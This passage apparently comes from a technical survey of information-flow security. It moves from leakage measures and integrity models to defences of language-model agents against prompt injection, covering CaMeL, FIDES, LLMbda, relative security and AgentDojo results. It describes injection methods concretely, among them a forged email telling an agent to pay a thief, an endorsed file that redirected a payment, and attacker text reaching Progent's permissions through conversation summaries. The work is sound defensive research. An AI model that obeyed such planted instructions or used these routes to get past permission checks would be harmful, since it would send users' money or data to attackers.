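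Most earlier work used Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to describe the secret. Leakage is then the average reduction in that number. Smith showed that this can be a poor guide to the attacker's chance, using two programs whose secret is a random number of 8*k* bits. With *k* = 8, the secret has 64 bits. The first program is

`if h mod 8 = 0 then l := h else l := 1`

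and the second copies the last nine bits of `h` into `l`.

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| chance of guessing the whole secret | just over 1 in 8 | 1 in 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

The first program publishes the whole secret one time in eight and reveals very little otherwise. Its average leakage by Shannon's measure is therefore lower than the second program's, but its min-entropy leakage is higher.

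### Capacity and the password check

The engineer often doesn't know how likely each secret is. The *capacity* of a program is the largest min-entropy leakage it can have, whatever the prior probabilities of the secrets. Since P(*h*) is never greater than *V*,

*V*′ ≤ *V* × Σ_*o* max_*h* P(*o* | *h*).

Call the sum *C*. The output can multiply the attacker's chance by at most *C*, and it reaches this limit exactly when all secrets are equally likely, so the capacity is log₂ *C*. For a deterministic program, *C* is the number of possible outputs. For the randomised registered-post mark, which has a 90% chance of being right, *C* is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. This matches the earlier example, in which a mark raised the clerk's confidence from 50% to 90%.

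A password check has two possible replies, so one check at most doubles the attacker's chance of guessing the password, and its capacity is one bit. Smith points out that *n* checks can distinguish only *n* + 1 cases: the first guess is right, the second is right, and so on, or all of them are wrong. The checks therefore multiply the chance by at most *n* + 1, rather than the 2^*n* that doubling at each check would give, and leak at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits.

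For a random four-digit PIN, three checks raise an attacker's chance of guessing it from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. The fourth chance is the guess the attacker can still make after three failures. If one customer in 20 chooses 1234, the attacker starts with a 5% chance, and three checks raise that to at most 20%.

The limit depends on what the attacker can learn from each reply. If the attacker instead learns whether the PIN is at least as large as the guess, a single check still has a capacity of one bit, but the attacker can halve the range each time and find any four-digit PIN within 14 checks. If an eight-character password check stops at the first mismatch, an attacker who can time it can distinguish nine outcomes per guess instead of two.

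### What the attacker stands to gain

The attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try is not always what matters. Smith compares his first program with one that always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret. Both leak about 61 bits. If the attacker gets several guesses, the second program is worse, because it always narrows the secret down to eight values. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first program may be worse, because the attacker knows when it has revealed the secret and can avoid guessing when it hasn't.

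Programs with equal scores can also differ in how much they help an attacker who wants something else. McIver, Meinicke and Morgan, in *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference*, describe three boxes of two balls each. Somebody picks a box at random, draws a ball and shows its colour. In the first version, the boxes contain zero, one and two white balls. In the second, they contain zero, zero and two. In both versions, seeing the colour raises the chance of guessing the box from 1/3 to 2/3. But an attacker who only wants to know whether it was the third box will be right 5/6 of the time in the first version and always in the second.

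*Gain functions*, the subject of Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, let an engineer describe such aims. A gain function *g*(*a*, *h*) gives the value to the attacker of taking action *a* when the secret is *h*. For one guess at the whole secret, the actions are the possible guesses, and the gain is 1 for the right one and 0 for any other. For the question about the third box, the actions are "yes" and "no". The attacker's best expected gains before and after seeing the output are

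*G* = max_*a* Σ_*h* P(*h*) *g*(*a*, *h*)

*G*′ = Σ_*o* max_*a* Σ_*h* P(*h*) P(*o* | *h*) *g*(*a*, *h*).

If gains are never negative, replacing each P(*o* | *h*) with its largest value over all secrets can't make *G*′ smaller. That largest value then comes out of the inner sum, which leaves

*G*′ ≤ *C* × *G*.

So the same number *C* that limits the increase for one guess also limits the factor by which any non-negative gain can increase, whatever the attacker wants and however likely each secret is. For both versions of the boxes, *C* is 2. The attacker's chance of answering the question about the third box correctly rises from 2/3 to 5/6 or 1, a factor of 1.25 or 1.5.

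The bound fails if the attacker's gain can be negative. Suppose there are four equally likely secrets, a right guess gains 1, a wrong guess loses 1, and the attacker may decline to guess. Without information, the attacker should decline, for a gain of 0. If a program reveals the secret, the gain rises to 1, and no finite factor bounds that increase. The alarm in Smith's example is a penalty of this kind.

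### Judging whether the release is harmless

Part of the bridging argument still works when a program satisfies delimited release. Let *e* be the released value, such as the average salary. With the low inputs fixed, and leaving aside runs that never finish, the output depends on the secret only through *e*. If the rest of the world depends on the secret only through the output, then for any later event *w*,

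P(*w* | *h*) = P(*w* | *e*).

Two payrolls with the same average therefore have the same consequences. The proof doesn't cover payrolls with different averages, so somebody has to predict what people will do once they know the average, which an engineer who relies on noninterference doesn't have to do. An average over 100 employees may be harmless, but in a department of two, either person can work out the other's salary from the average. Sabelfeld and Sands consider adding "why" to their four questions, but conclude that the reasons for a release belong to the design stage.

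Under an intransitive policy, someone has to judge whether the named component releases only what it should. If the encryption unit and the bypass are the only routes from the red side to the black side, the black side's network receives only the information about the red side's messages that those two units pass on. An inspector can then concentrate on the two units, but has to decide how much a header may reveal.

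A capacity bound covers anything the attacker might do with the output, as long as the attacker's gains aren't negative. But it limits only the factor by which the output can increase the attacker's gain, so somebody has to estimate the gain without the output and decide whether *C* times that gain is tolerable. They also have to count how often attackers can try. If a bank allows three attempts at a random four-digit PIN, a thief with one stolen card has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting in. A thief who can make three attempts on each of a million accounts would open about 300 on average.

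## Does the same property keep untrusted inputs from steering a system?

A thief can steal from the payroll firm without learning anybody's salary. The thief can pose as Ada in an email that gives a new bank account, and the theft succeeds if the payment program acts on it. The firm wants Ada's pay to reach Ada no matter what strangers write to it. Noninterference can express part of this requirement if untrusted inputs take the place of secrets and trusted outputs or actions take the place of public outputs.

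### The definition turned round

Give every variable the label *trusted* or *untrusted*, and write σ₁ ≈ σ₂ if two memories agree on every trusted variable, however much they differ on the untrusted ones. A deterministic program *c* satisfies *integrity noninterference* if, for all memories σ₁ and σ₂:

if σ₁ ≈ σ₂, and *c* turns σ₁ into σ₁′ and σ₂ into σ₂′, then σ₁′ ≈ σ₂′.

This is Smith's definition with "trusted" for "low" and "untrusted" for "high". It means that changing the untrusted inputs never changes the trusted results.

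In the payment program, let `register` (the account on file for Ada) and `payee` be trusted, and let `message` and `archive` be untrusted. This program satisfies the definition, because the payee is the same for every message:

`payee := register; archive := message`

The program `payee := account_in(message)` violates it directly. A subtler violation never copies anything from the email:

`if urgent(message) then payee := old_account else payee := register`

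Both accounts come from the firm's own files, but the sender chooses between them by writing "urgent". This is an implicit flow, as in Denning and Denning's example. A security type system can catch it with the same rules as before, if it treats trusted variables as low and untrusted ones as high.

### Biba's levels

Kenneth Biba worked out such a reversal for military computers in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency. No single secrecy level can let everyone read the database and almost nobody change it. Biba therefore gave programs and files a separate integrity level, which for a file reflects how much damage an unauthorised change could do.

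Under his *strict integrity policy*, a program may read only files at its own level or higher, and write only to files at its own level or lower. Information then can't move up. If a program *s* reads file *f* and writes to file *f′*, then

level(*f′*) ≤ level(*s*) ≤ level(*f*),

and the same reasoning applies at each step of a longer chain. This is the policy that people usually mean by "the Biba model", but the MITRE report also describes two looser ones. Suppose the payment program and the payment file have a high level and the email has a low one:

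| Policy | May the program read the email? | May it then write to the payment file? |
|---|---|---|
| strict integrity | no | yes |
| low-water mark | yes, but the program's level drops to low | no |
| ring | yes | yes |

Under the low-water mark policy, a program's level never rises once it has fallen, so a payment program that opens one email can't pay anybody until someone restarts it. Biba called this "disagreeable". The ring policy keeps low-level programs away from the payment file but relies on high-level programs to check whatever they read, so it would allow `payee := account_in(message)`.

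The strict policy would prevent that program from running, but it would also stop the harmless one from opening the email to archive it. Like the early secrecy systems that Denning and Denning described, it restricts what a program may read, regardless of how the program uses what it reads.

### Clark and Wilson's objection

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson objected that commercial firms care mainly about fraud and error, which integrity levels do little to prevent. Under Biba's rules, for example, a payroll officer with the highest level may write anything to the payment file, including a salary for an employee who doesn't exist. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) summarised Clark and Wilson's proposal after a workshop in October 1987.

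Clark and Wilson wanted people to change important data only through *well-formed transactions*, procedures that someone has certified to keep valid data valid. They modeled these on double-entry bookkeeping, where every payment out of one account needs a matching entry in another, so an auditor can notice when the two don't balance. They also required *separation of duty*. If one employee adds people to the payroll and another approves the payments, both must be dishonest for the company to pay an invented employee. Data from outside enters through a procedure that must either turn it into a valid record or reject it.

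These requirements are a different kind of property from a limit on influence. "The books balance after every transaction" is a property of single runs, whereas integrity noninterference compares two runs. A program can satisfy either one without the other. For example, a program that pays whatever account an email names, and records the payment correctly on both sides of the books, keeps them balanced but lets a thief's email direct the money. Integrity noninterference still holds for a program that ignores all email but omits one of the two entries, which leaves the books unbalanced.

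### Where secrecy and integrity differ

However badly or maliciously a program was written, it can't leak a secret it never receives. But as Purdue University's *Access Control* notes, a program can introduce bad data without reading any. If the payment program looks up Ben's account whenever it should pay Ada, it sends the money to the wrong person without any outside influence. Biba accepted this limit. He counted a system as having integrity if it follows a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is good. He assumed somebody had checked the system's behaviour at the start, and left errors inside a program to program verification.

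An attacker who can't change a payment may still be able to stop it:

`while message = "stop" do skip; payee := register`

Any two finished runs with the same register choose the same payee, so the program satisfies the definition above. But the sender can still stop Ada from being paid by keeping the program from finishing. A leak through termination may be tolerable for a secret, but for a payment, failing to finish may be the entire harm. A stricter definition could count termination as a trusted output, but it would cover a sender who delays the payment by flooding the firm's mail server only if the engineer's model also included time and the shared machine.

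Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, distinguish two quantities an engineer might measure. *Contamination* is how much untrusted information reaches trusted outputs, and it corresponds exactly to leakage in secrecy research. *Suppression* is how much information the outputs have lost, and it has no counterpart for secrecy. One form, *channel suppression*, is the information a noisy channel loses between its inputs and outputs. Another, *program suppression*, is the information about a program's correct output that is lost because of attackers or programming errors.

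Suppose the correct account is equally likely to be any of four, numbered 0 to 3, and the message is an unrelated random number from 0 to 3. In Shannon's measure, contamination is the number of bits that someone who already knows the correct account can learn about the message from the trusted outputs. Program suppression is the number of bits about the correct account that someone still lacks after seeing those outputs.

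| What the program does | Contamination | Program suppression |
|---|---|---|
| pays the correct account | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| always pays account 0 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| adds the message to the correct account number, starting again at 0 after 3 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| pays the correct account and copies the message into a trusted log | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| swaps account 0 with 3, and 1 with 2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

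The program that swaps accounts never pays the right one, but it has zero contamination and zero suppression because anyone who knows about the swap can work out the correct account from the wrong one. So an engineer who finds neither problem still has to check that the output is correct. Even a small amount of contamination can send the money to a thief, since one bit is enough to choose between Ada's account and the thief's.

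*Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*, by Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, gives a method for calculating these measures for programs in a small language. The results depend on the probability the engineer assigns to each input, but an attacker who chooses the message needn't follow those probabilities.

### Endorsement

Useful systems have to act on outside data, whether the system is a payment program or a language-model agent that handles the firm's mail. Ada does sometimes change banks, and the firm then has to pay into an account that it learned about from a message. Security researchers call it *endorsement* when a program deliberately treats untrusted information as trusted:

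`form := endorse(message); if confirmed(form) then register := account_in(form)`

Here `confirmed` is true if the officer has phoned Ada on the number in her file and she has agreed to the change. The program violates integrity noninterference because Ada could not change her account otherwise. A `declassify` command breaks noninterference for secrets in the same way.

Endorsement and declassification also affect each other, because an attacker may use control over untrusted data to influence what a program releases. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, consider attackers who can read public variables and change untrusted ones. These attackers can also *maul* data, changing an untrusted value in a way that depends on information they can't read. In practice, a process with permission to write to a file but not to read it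 can still erase the first page, and some encryption schemes let an attacker alter a message predictably without decrypting it.

Kanniwadi and Myers define four properties by asking which of these powers help an attacker. A program has a property if, for every attacker, some weaker attacker can bring about the same trusted outputs and reveal the same information:

| Property | What the weaker attacker can do |
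|---|---|
| noninterference, for secrecy and integrity together | neither read nor change anything |
| robust declassification | read, but change nothing |
| transparent endorsement | supply values of their own, but neither read nor maul |
| nonmalleable information flow | read and supply values of their own, but not maul |

**Robust declassification** prevents attackers from influencing what a program releases. Kanniwadi and Myers give a one-line program that violates it:

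`p := u * s`

Here `s` is secret, `p` is public, and `u` is untrusted and starts at 0. An attacker who only watches sees 0 and learns nothing about `s`, but one who sets `u` to 1 sees `s`.

**Transparent endorsement** allows a program to endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, illustrate the danger with a password checker, which in shortened form is:

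`g := endorse(guess); unlocked := (g = password)`

The programmer has labeled `guess` "secret". Copying one secret into another breaks no secrecy rule, so an attacker who doesn't know the password can supply code that runs `guess := password` and unlocks the system. Labeling `guess` as readable by the guesser prevents this, because the type checker would then reject the copy as a leak.

**Nonmalleable information flow** is for programs that need both endorsement and declassification. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob, roughly as follows:

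`a := endorse(alice_bid); b := endorse(bob_bid); if a > b then winner := "Alice" else winner := "Bob"`

The auctioneer then announces the winner. If both bids are labeled too secret for either bidder to read, Bob can submit `alice_bid + 1`. When Alice bids 300, Bob bids 301 and wins without seeing her bid. Labeling each bid so that its own bidder can read it prevents this, because Alice's secret may not flow into a variable that Bob can read.

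The auction also shows why the other two properties can be too strict. Even when Bob can't cheat, his choice of bid affects what the result reveals about Alice's bid, so the auction fails robust declassification as Kanniwadi and Myers define it. It also fails their version of transparent endorsement, because Bob reads the result. Nonmalleable flow allows Bob's bid to affect what is revealed and allows him to read the result, and forbids only the mauling.

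The 2017 definition of nonmalleable flow is stricter in some cases because it counts each endorsement as an event itself. Suppose the auctioneer endorses the bids in the same unsafe way but always returns 0. The 2017 definition rejects this program, but Kanniwadi and Myers accept it because mauling a bid can't change the result.

Cecchetti and colleagues enforce their properties with two matching rules in a type system. A program may declassify only information that is trusted enough, and may endorse only information that isn't too secret. Data that is both secret from the attackers and open to their influence must therefore stay secret and untrusted. The rules also block Wittbold and Johnson's program, which releases a bit that the high user can compute from other secrets. To release it, the program would have to treat the high user's reply as trusted, which the endorsement rule forbids.

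### Steering an action and getting it right

The bridging argument also applies to the payment, with the message replacing the secret and the program's action replacing the low output. If the message doesn't affect the action, and could affect the money only through the action, then someone who controls only the message can't make a theft more likely.

The argument fails if the message can affect where the money goes in some other way, for instance by persuading the officer to edit the register by hand. It also fails if the register held a thief's account before the run, since the firm would then have labelled false data as trusted.

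When the premises hold, they support the requirement that no outsider steer the payment, but the payment can still be wrong. If Ada writes to say that her old account has closed, the program that ignores email will still send her pay to the closed account. The program with endorsement can pay her correctly because it lets a message influence the payee.

For programs that use endorsement, Kanniwadi and Myers give a machine-checked proof of a narrower guarantee. If a program passes their type system, any attacker is equivalent to one who can only supply values at `endorse` commands and read results at `declassify` commands. An auditor can therefore concentrate on those commands. In the payroll program, the auditor would have to decide whether a phone call to the number on file is good enough evidence that the request came from Ada, and how easily a thief could have changed that number first.

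## Can language-model agents be given such a guarantee?

The payment program in the earlier examples took one field from an email, such as an account number. A language-model agent reads the whole message and then chooses what to do, using tools that can send email, edit files or move money. The payroll firm would like integrity noninterference from such an agent, so that nothing a stranger writes can change whom it pays. Researchers have proved a property of this kind for every agent written in one small programming language. The property protects a payment only if the agent doesn't endorse untrusted data along the way, and some ordinary tasks require endorsement.

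### Prompt injection

Suppose the officer tells an agent, "Ada has emailed her expenses claim. Pay her the total." But a thief sent the email in Ada's name. It claims 120, and its last line tells the agent to send the money to a new account. If the agent obeys that line, the thief has carried out a *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text that it should only have read.

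*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form. Programmers stopped those attacks by fixing the structure of the command before adding the form's contents, so the database never treats the contents as commands. A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens, and the probabilities for each new token depend on the whole sequence. A line in an email the model reads can therefore affect anything it writes afterwards, even if the line doesn't look like an instruction.

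Training makes models less likely to obey such lines. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier. But attackers succeed more often when they can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They also cite Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks against twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Many of those defences had reportedly stopped almost everything when tested against fixed lists of attacks.

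The cautious rule is that anything a model writes after reading untrusted text is also untrusted. Under this rule, an agent that has read an untrusted email can't choose a payee, so designers have to keep such emails away from the part of the agent that chooses payees.

### One payment in three designs

Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A *planner* chooses the tool calls and never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but can only return values. The three designs below combine this split with labels on data.

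In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner turns the officer's request into code before anything opens the email:

`email := read_email("Ada"); total := ask(email, "What is the total?"); pay(register("Ada"), total)`

Here `ask` calls the quarantined model. The thief's last line can't add a payment or change the payee, because the code is already complete, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong total. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels `email` and everything computed from it as untrusted, and checks a policy before each tool call. The payee comes from the firm's register, so it passes a rule that payees must be trusted. The firm has to decide whether to accept an untrusted total, and if it does, the thief can make it overpay Ada.

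FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, uses a fixed loop in which the planner picks tool calls as it goes. Dongol (2026) explains in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that FIDES labels every message and tool result, and allows a call only if the decision to make it was based on trusted input. If the planner has read the email, FIDES blocks the payment. The planner can avoid this by having the quarantined model read the email instead. FIDES also has an optional exception for answers with few possible values. If the firm pays a flat 120 and only needs to know whether the email contains a claim, FIDES can let a yes-or-no answer through. The thief can then trigger or prevent the payment but can't redirect it.

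*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) takes a more general approach with LLMbda, a programming language for agents. An LLMbda program can `fork` a conversation with a model, which makes a temporary copy, and `clear` a conversation, which empties it. To find the total, the program forks the conversation, clears the copy, queries the model about the email in that copy and then discards it. The program receives the total with an untrusted label, and the main conversation never contains the email.

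If a programmer puts the email in the main conversation by mistake, LLMbda's interpreter marks that whole conversation as untrusted. Any payee or code that the model then produces gets the same label, and the payment tool rejects the payee. The labels prevent the theft, and keeping the email in a separate conversation lets the agent finish the task.

### The LLMbda theorem

Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program satisfies *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*.

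Each label *m* defines an observer who sees only the values whose labels may flow to *m*. For integrity, choose *m* so that the observer sees all trusted values and no untrusted ones. Take two starting points, each consisting of a program and a conversation, that look the same to this observer. In the payroll example, they might differ only in the text of the email. Let P₀(*q*) and P₁(*q*) be the probabilities that the two runs finish with a result that looks like *q* to the observer. Each set of probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish and others stop when a policy check fails. The theorem says that there is a function ω such that, for every *q*,

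P₀(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and P₁(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*), with Σ_*q* ω(*q*) ≤ 1.

The smallest possible ω takes the larger of the two probabilities for each result, so an equivalent condition is

Σ_*q* max(P₀(*q*), P₁(*q*)) ≤ 1.

Suppose that with an honest email the agent pays Ada with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops. Here are three ways it might behave with the thief's email:

| Pays Ada | Pays the thief | Stops | Sum of the larger probabilities | Allowed? |
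|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 | yes |

The first row shows that the thief may be able to stop Ada's payment, as in the termination example for integrity. Under the theorem, an email can only make runs stop. For the last row to occur, the program would therefore have to choose the thief's account in a tenth of runs whatever the email said, and then stop those runs if the email was honest.

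Garby and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two distributions, measured as half the sum of |P₀(*q*) − P₁(*q*)|, is at most the average of the two probabilities of stopping. In the last row, both numbers are 0.05. If the agent always finishes, the two distributions are identical.

Their first definition compared only the runs that finish, and it was wrong. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to pay today or tomorrow, and an email stops every run that would pay tomorrow. Among finished runs, the chance of paying today rises from 1/2 to 1, even though the email only stopped runs.

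The proof constructs ω with an imaginary interpreter that replaces any computation with a dummy value as soon as the computation's label becomes one the observer can't see. This interpreter gives the same distribution for both emails, because it never uses anything they affect. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter, because skipping a computation removes any chance that it gets stuck. Its distribution can therefore serve as ω for both runs.

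The theorem covers code that a model writes during the run. Even if a thief controlled the model completely, the model's code could reach the bank only through the payment tool, and the tool's check would still run. FIDES also has a noninterference theorem, but it covers only FIDES's fixed loop. CaMeL has no comparable theorem.

Garby and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and also wrote the interpreter in it. A further theorem shows that the interpreter produces results with the probabilities used in the proof. The theorem assumes that each answer from the model comes from a fixed distribution that depends only on the conversation so far. This may not hold for a service whose answers vary with the other requests in a batch.

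### Endorsement in LLMbda

Suppose the officer instead says, "Pay this invoice," and the account number appears only in the invoice. The payment tool rejects an untrusted payee, so the agent has to endorse the account number first. LLMbda has an `endorse` command for this, but the theorem for programs that use it is weaker.

Each label has an integrity part and a secrecy part. The weaker theorem applies the same condition, but only to observers who can see both trusted and untrusted values. That is, if the integrity part of *m* is the highest possible, the inequality above holds at level *m*, whatever the program endorses. So no endorsement can cause a secret to leak. The theorem does not cover whether the invoice's author can choose the payee, because the program has just allowed that.

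A program can limit the damage by endorsing only a choice from a short list. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category for use in the reply's subject line. With *n* categories, the email's sender controls at most log₂ *n* bits of the subject line.

### Gaps in the earlier designs

Garby and colleagues report two ways for secrets to escape from CaMeL. One of them relies on a branch that the program doesn't take. Rewritten for the payroll office, their example is roughly:

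`rich := true; tmp := true; if salary > 5000 then tmp := false; if tmp then rich := false; if rich then send_email("rich")`

If the salary is above 5,000, the first branch sets `tmp` to false and gives it a secret label. The next branch then doesn't run, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label. Otherwise, `tmp` stays true and public, and the program sets `rich` to false, again with a public label. In both cases `rich` reveals whether the salary is above 5,000, and CaMeL allows the email. Sabelfeld and Myers described this problem for monitors that check each assignment as it happens. J. S. Fenton published the original version in 1974.

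The other leak comes from code outside the interpreter. When a plan fails, an ordinary Python loop that doesn't track labels runs CaMeL again. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Code that adapts its next attempt to the previous result can extract the whole secret, as in Birgisson and Sabelfeld's attacks on repeated runs.

LLMbda stops a run that tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Stopping can reveal one bit, but no untracked loop inside the agent can repeat the leak. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, tests its plan on a mock bank with invented data, where error messages can't contain anything from a real email. It writes the final plan before it sees the real account. These tests don't show label errors, so a plan can pass them and still fail on the real account.

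### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools while an attacker plants instructions in the data. Its banking section has 16 tasks and nine attacks, which make 144 pairs. Garby and colleagues ran each pair three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs of Randori. They also ran CaMeL, both with its policy checks and without them:

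| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
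| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

CaMeL's attack totals are smaller because some of its runs didn't complete. Its policies stopped every attack in the completed runs, but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. Other systems also complete fewer tasks with such policies on. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which enforces comparable policies in Haskell and completed 8 of 21 workplace-chat tasks with its policies on, compared with 15 without them.

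Randori's much higher completion rate isn't directly comparable with CaMeL's, because Garby and colleagues gave Randori less strict policies. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are also about 20 percentage points either way. CaMeL's designers reported a smaller drop in task completion across the whole benchmark. According to Narisetty and colleagues, they found that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

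The attack figures only partly test the labels. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool that a plan for the user's task would never call, so the attack should fail even without labels. The other 47 pairs do test the labels. Randori ran on those pairs 423 times across the three models and failed twice.

Both failures came from the same pair of user task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file with a different payment request. Randori's plan endorsed the file's contents, so the payment tool accepted the attacker's account. When Garby and colleagues removed `endorse`, the attack failed.

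These failures don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't limit what endorsed data can do, but they show that it doesn't guarantee what the user wanted. The user asked for the file to determine the payment, and the attacker's file did so just as a genuine one would have. An attack on this same task also succeeded against CaMeL, whose designers placed it outside their threat model.

### Dongol's objection

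Dongol argues that noninterference is the wrong requirement for the user's secrets as well. His example is an assistant that replies to emailed meeting requests with the user's availability. Its replies depend on the user's calendar, so it violates noninterference when it works as intended. A declassification policy could permit the replies, but somebody would have to write one for each task.

His alternative is *relative security*. It compares the agent with an imaginary *reference agent*, which follows the same plan and has the same tool restrictions, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. An agent leaks the difference between two secrets if an attacker who sends the same emails in both cases sees different messages come back. The agent is relatively secure if, for any secrets σ₁ and σ₂,

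the agent leaks the difference between σ₁ and σ₂ ⇒ the reference agent does too.

The attacker may need to send different emails to the reference agent. Dongol uses two examples to show what this allows:

- **Meeting reply.** The attacker writes, "Send your calendar," and the agent obeys. Relative security allows this, because the attacker could have got the same calendar from the reference agent with a genuine meeting request.
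- **Reset code.** The agent also holds a private code for resetting a password, and the attacker writes, "Also include the reset code." Relative security rules this out, because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

The freedom to choose other emails can also permit too much. Suppose the payroll firm's agent answers one question of the form "Does Ada earn this amount?" with yes or no, and an injection makes it send her exact salary. An attacker could tell any two salaries apart by asking the reference agent about one of them. The agent is therefore relatively secure, even though the injection reveals the whole salary and a single question usually rules out just one amount. Dongol gives a similar example and defines a stricter version, *uniform* relative security, which this agent fails because the emails to the reference agent can't depend on the secrets.

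### The fence theorem

Dongol's main positive result concerns a *fence*, which takes tools away from the agent when it first reads untrusted text. If the fence permanently removes every tool that an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, because an injected call can only come after the agent has read the attacker's text. By then the tool is gone, and the attacker cannot see the refusal. The calls in the plan itself have the same results for the agent and the reference agent.

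Raising the fence a few steps after the agent reads the email is unsafe, because an injected call can send a secret in between. Giving the agent its tools back later is also unsafe unless it starts a fresh conversation, because the old email could still affect the model.

For the expenses claim, a fence that removes the payment tool would block Ada's payment too. Relative security doesn't count this as a fault, because the reference agent loses the same tool. Dongol points out that a system that refuses every call is trivially secure, so engineers have to test separately whether the agent can do its job.

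An agent that must act after reading can ask the user for approval. Dongol found that approving only the tool is unsafe, because an injected call can use up the approval before the planned one. If the user approves the exact call, including its arguments, an injected call can only duplicate what the user approved. The attacker may still learn something from the timing. For example, a message that goes out early can reveal that the private value in the injected call matched the approved one.

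Dongol also modelled labels like CaMeL's. When the labels are checked, his agent is secure only because it cannot send any private value, even in the honest reply. If the plan sends 1 or 0 depending on an answer from the quarantined model, both constants pass the check, but the choice between them can leak a secret. CaMeL has a stricter mode that should prevent this leak, but Dongol left that mode for future work.

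The proofs, which Dongol produced with Claude Code and checked with the proof assistant Isabelle, rest on many assumptions. The fence theorem covers injections that make a single call, and a model that obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The attacker can't observe timing, and the definition compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between reads. Dongol also excludes:

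- injections that make the agent act without leaking anything, such as redirecting a payment;
- agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, since they have no fixed plan to give to the reference agent;
- tools whose reply depends on the call, such as a search engine run by the attacker;
- errors by the planner, malicious tool descriptions, groups of agents and side channels.

Relative security addresses only what strangers learn. The payroll firm also needs to control where the money goes, so relative security can't replace integrity noninterference there.

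### Tests against attackers who adapt

A theorem about LLMbda's interpreter holds for every possible email, while a count of successful attacks on AgentDojo covers only the attacks in that benchmark. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for defences outside the model comes from fixed sets of attacks like this one. The twelve earlier defences had also looked strong on that kind of evidence.

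Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of Progent, a defence in which a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls and ordinary software enforces the list. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one handmade attack, so they treat the result as a single data point. They didn't test attacks optimised by computer using the model's weights. The result also doesn't carry over directly to CaMeL, FIDES or LLMbda, which work differently.

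Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that *AutoDojo*, another adaptive evaluation, found defences of this general class to be the most robust. But they also found a way around Progent that leaves its enforcement intact. When a conversation gets too long, the software around an agent has a model summarise the earlier part. They recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and the software inserted every one as a message from the user. Progent reads the user's request from that position, so an attacker's text can reach it through the summary.

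In one test, the user had already named the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different one. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, the permissions that Progent derived from the summary allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases, or 59% when a different model wrote the permissions. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed that account. Fei and colleagues had changed Progent to write new permissions for each request. They did this because the original version, which writes permissions once per session, let the agent complete only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% after the change.

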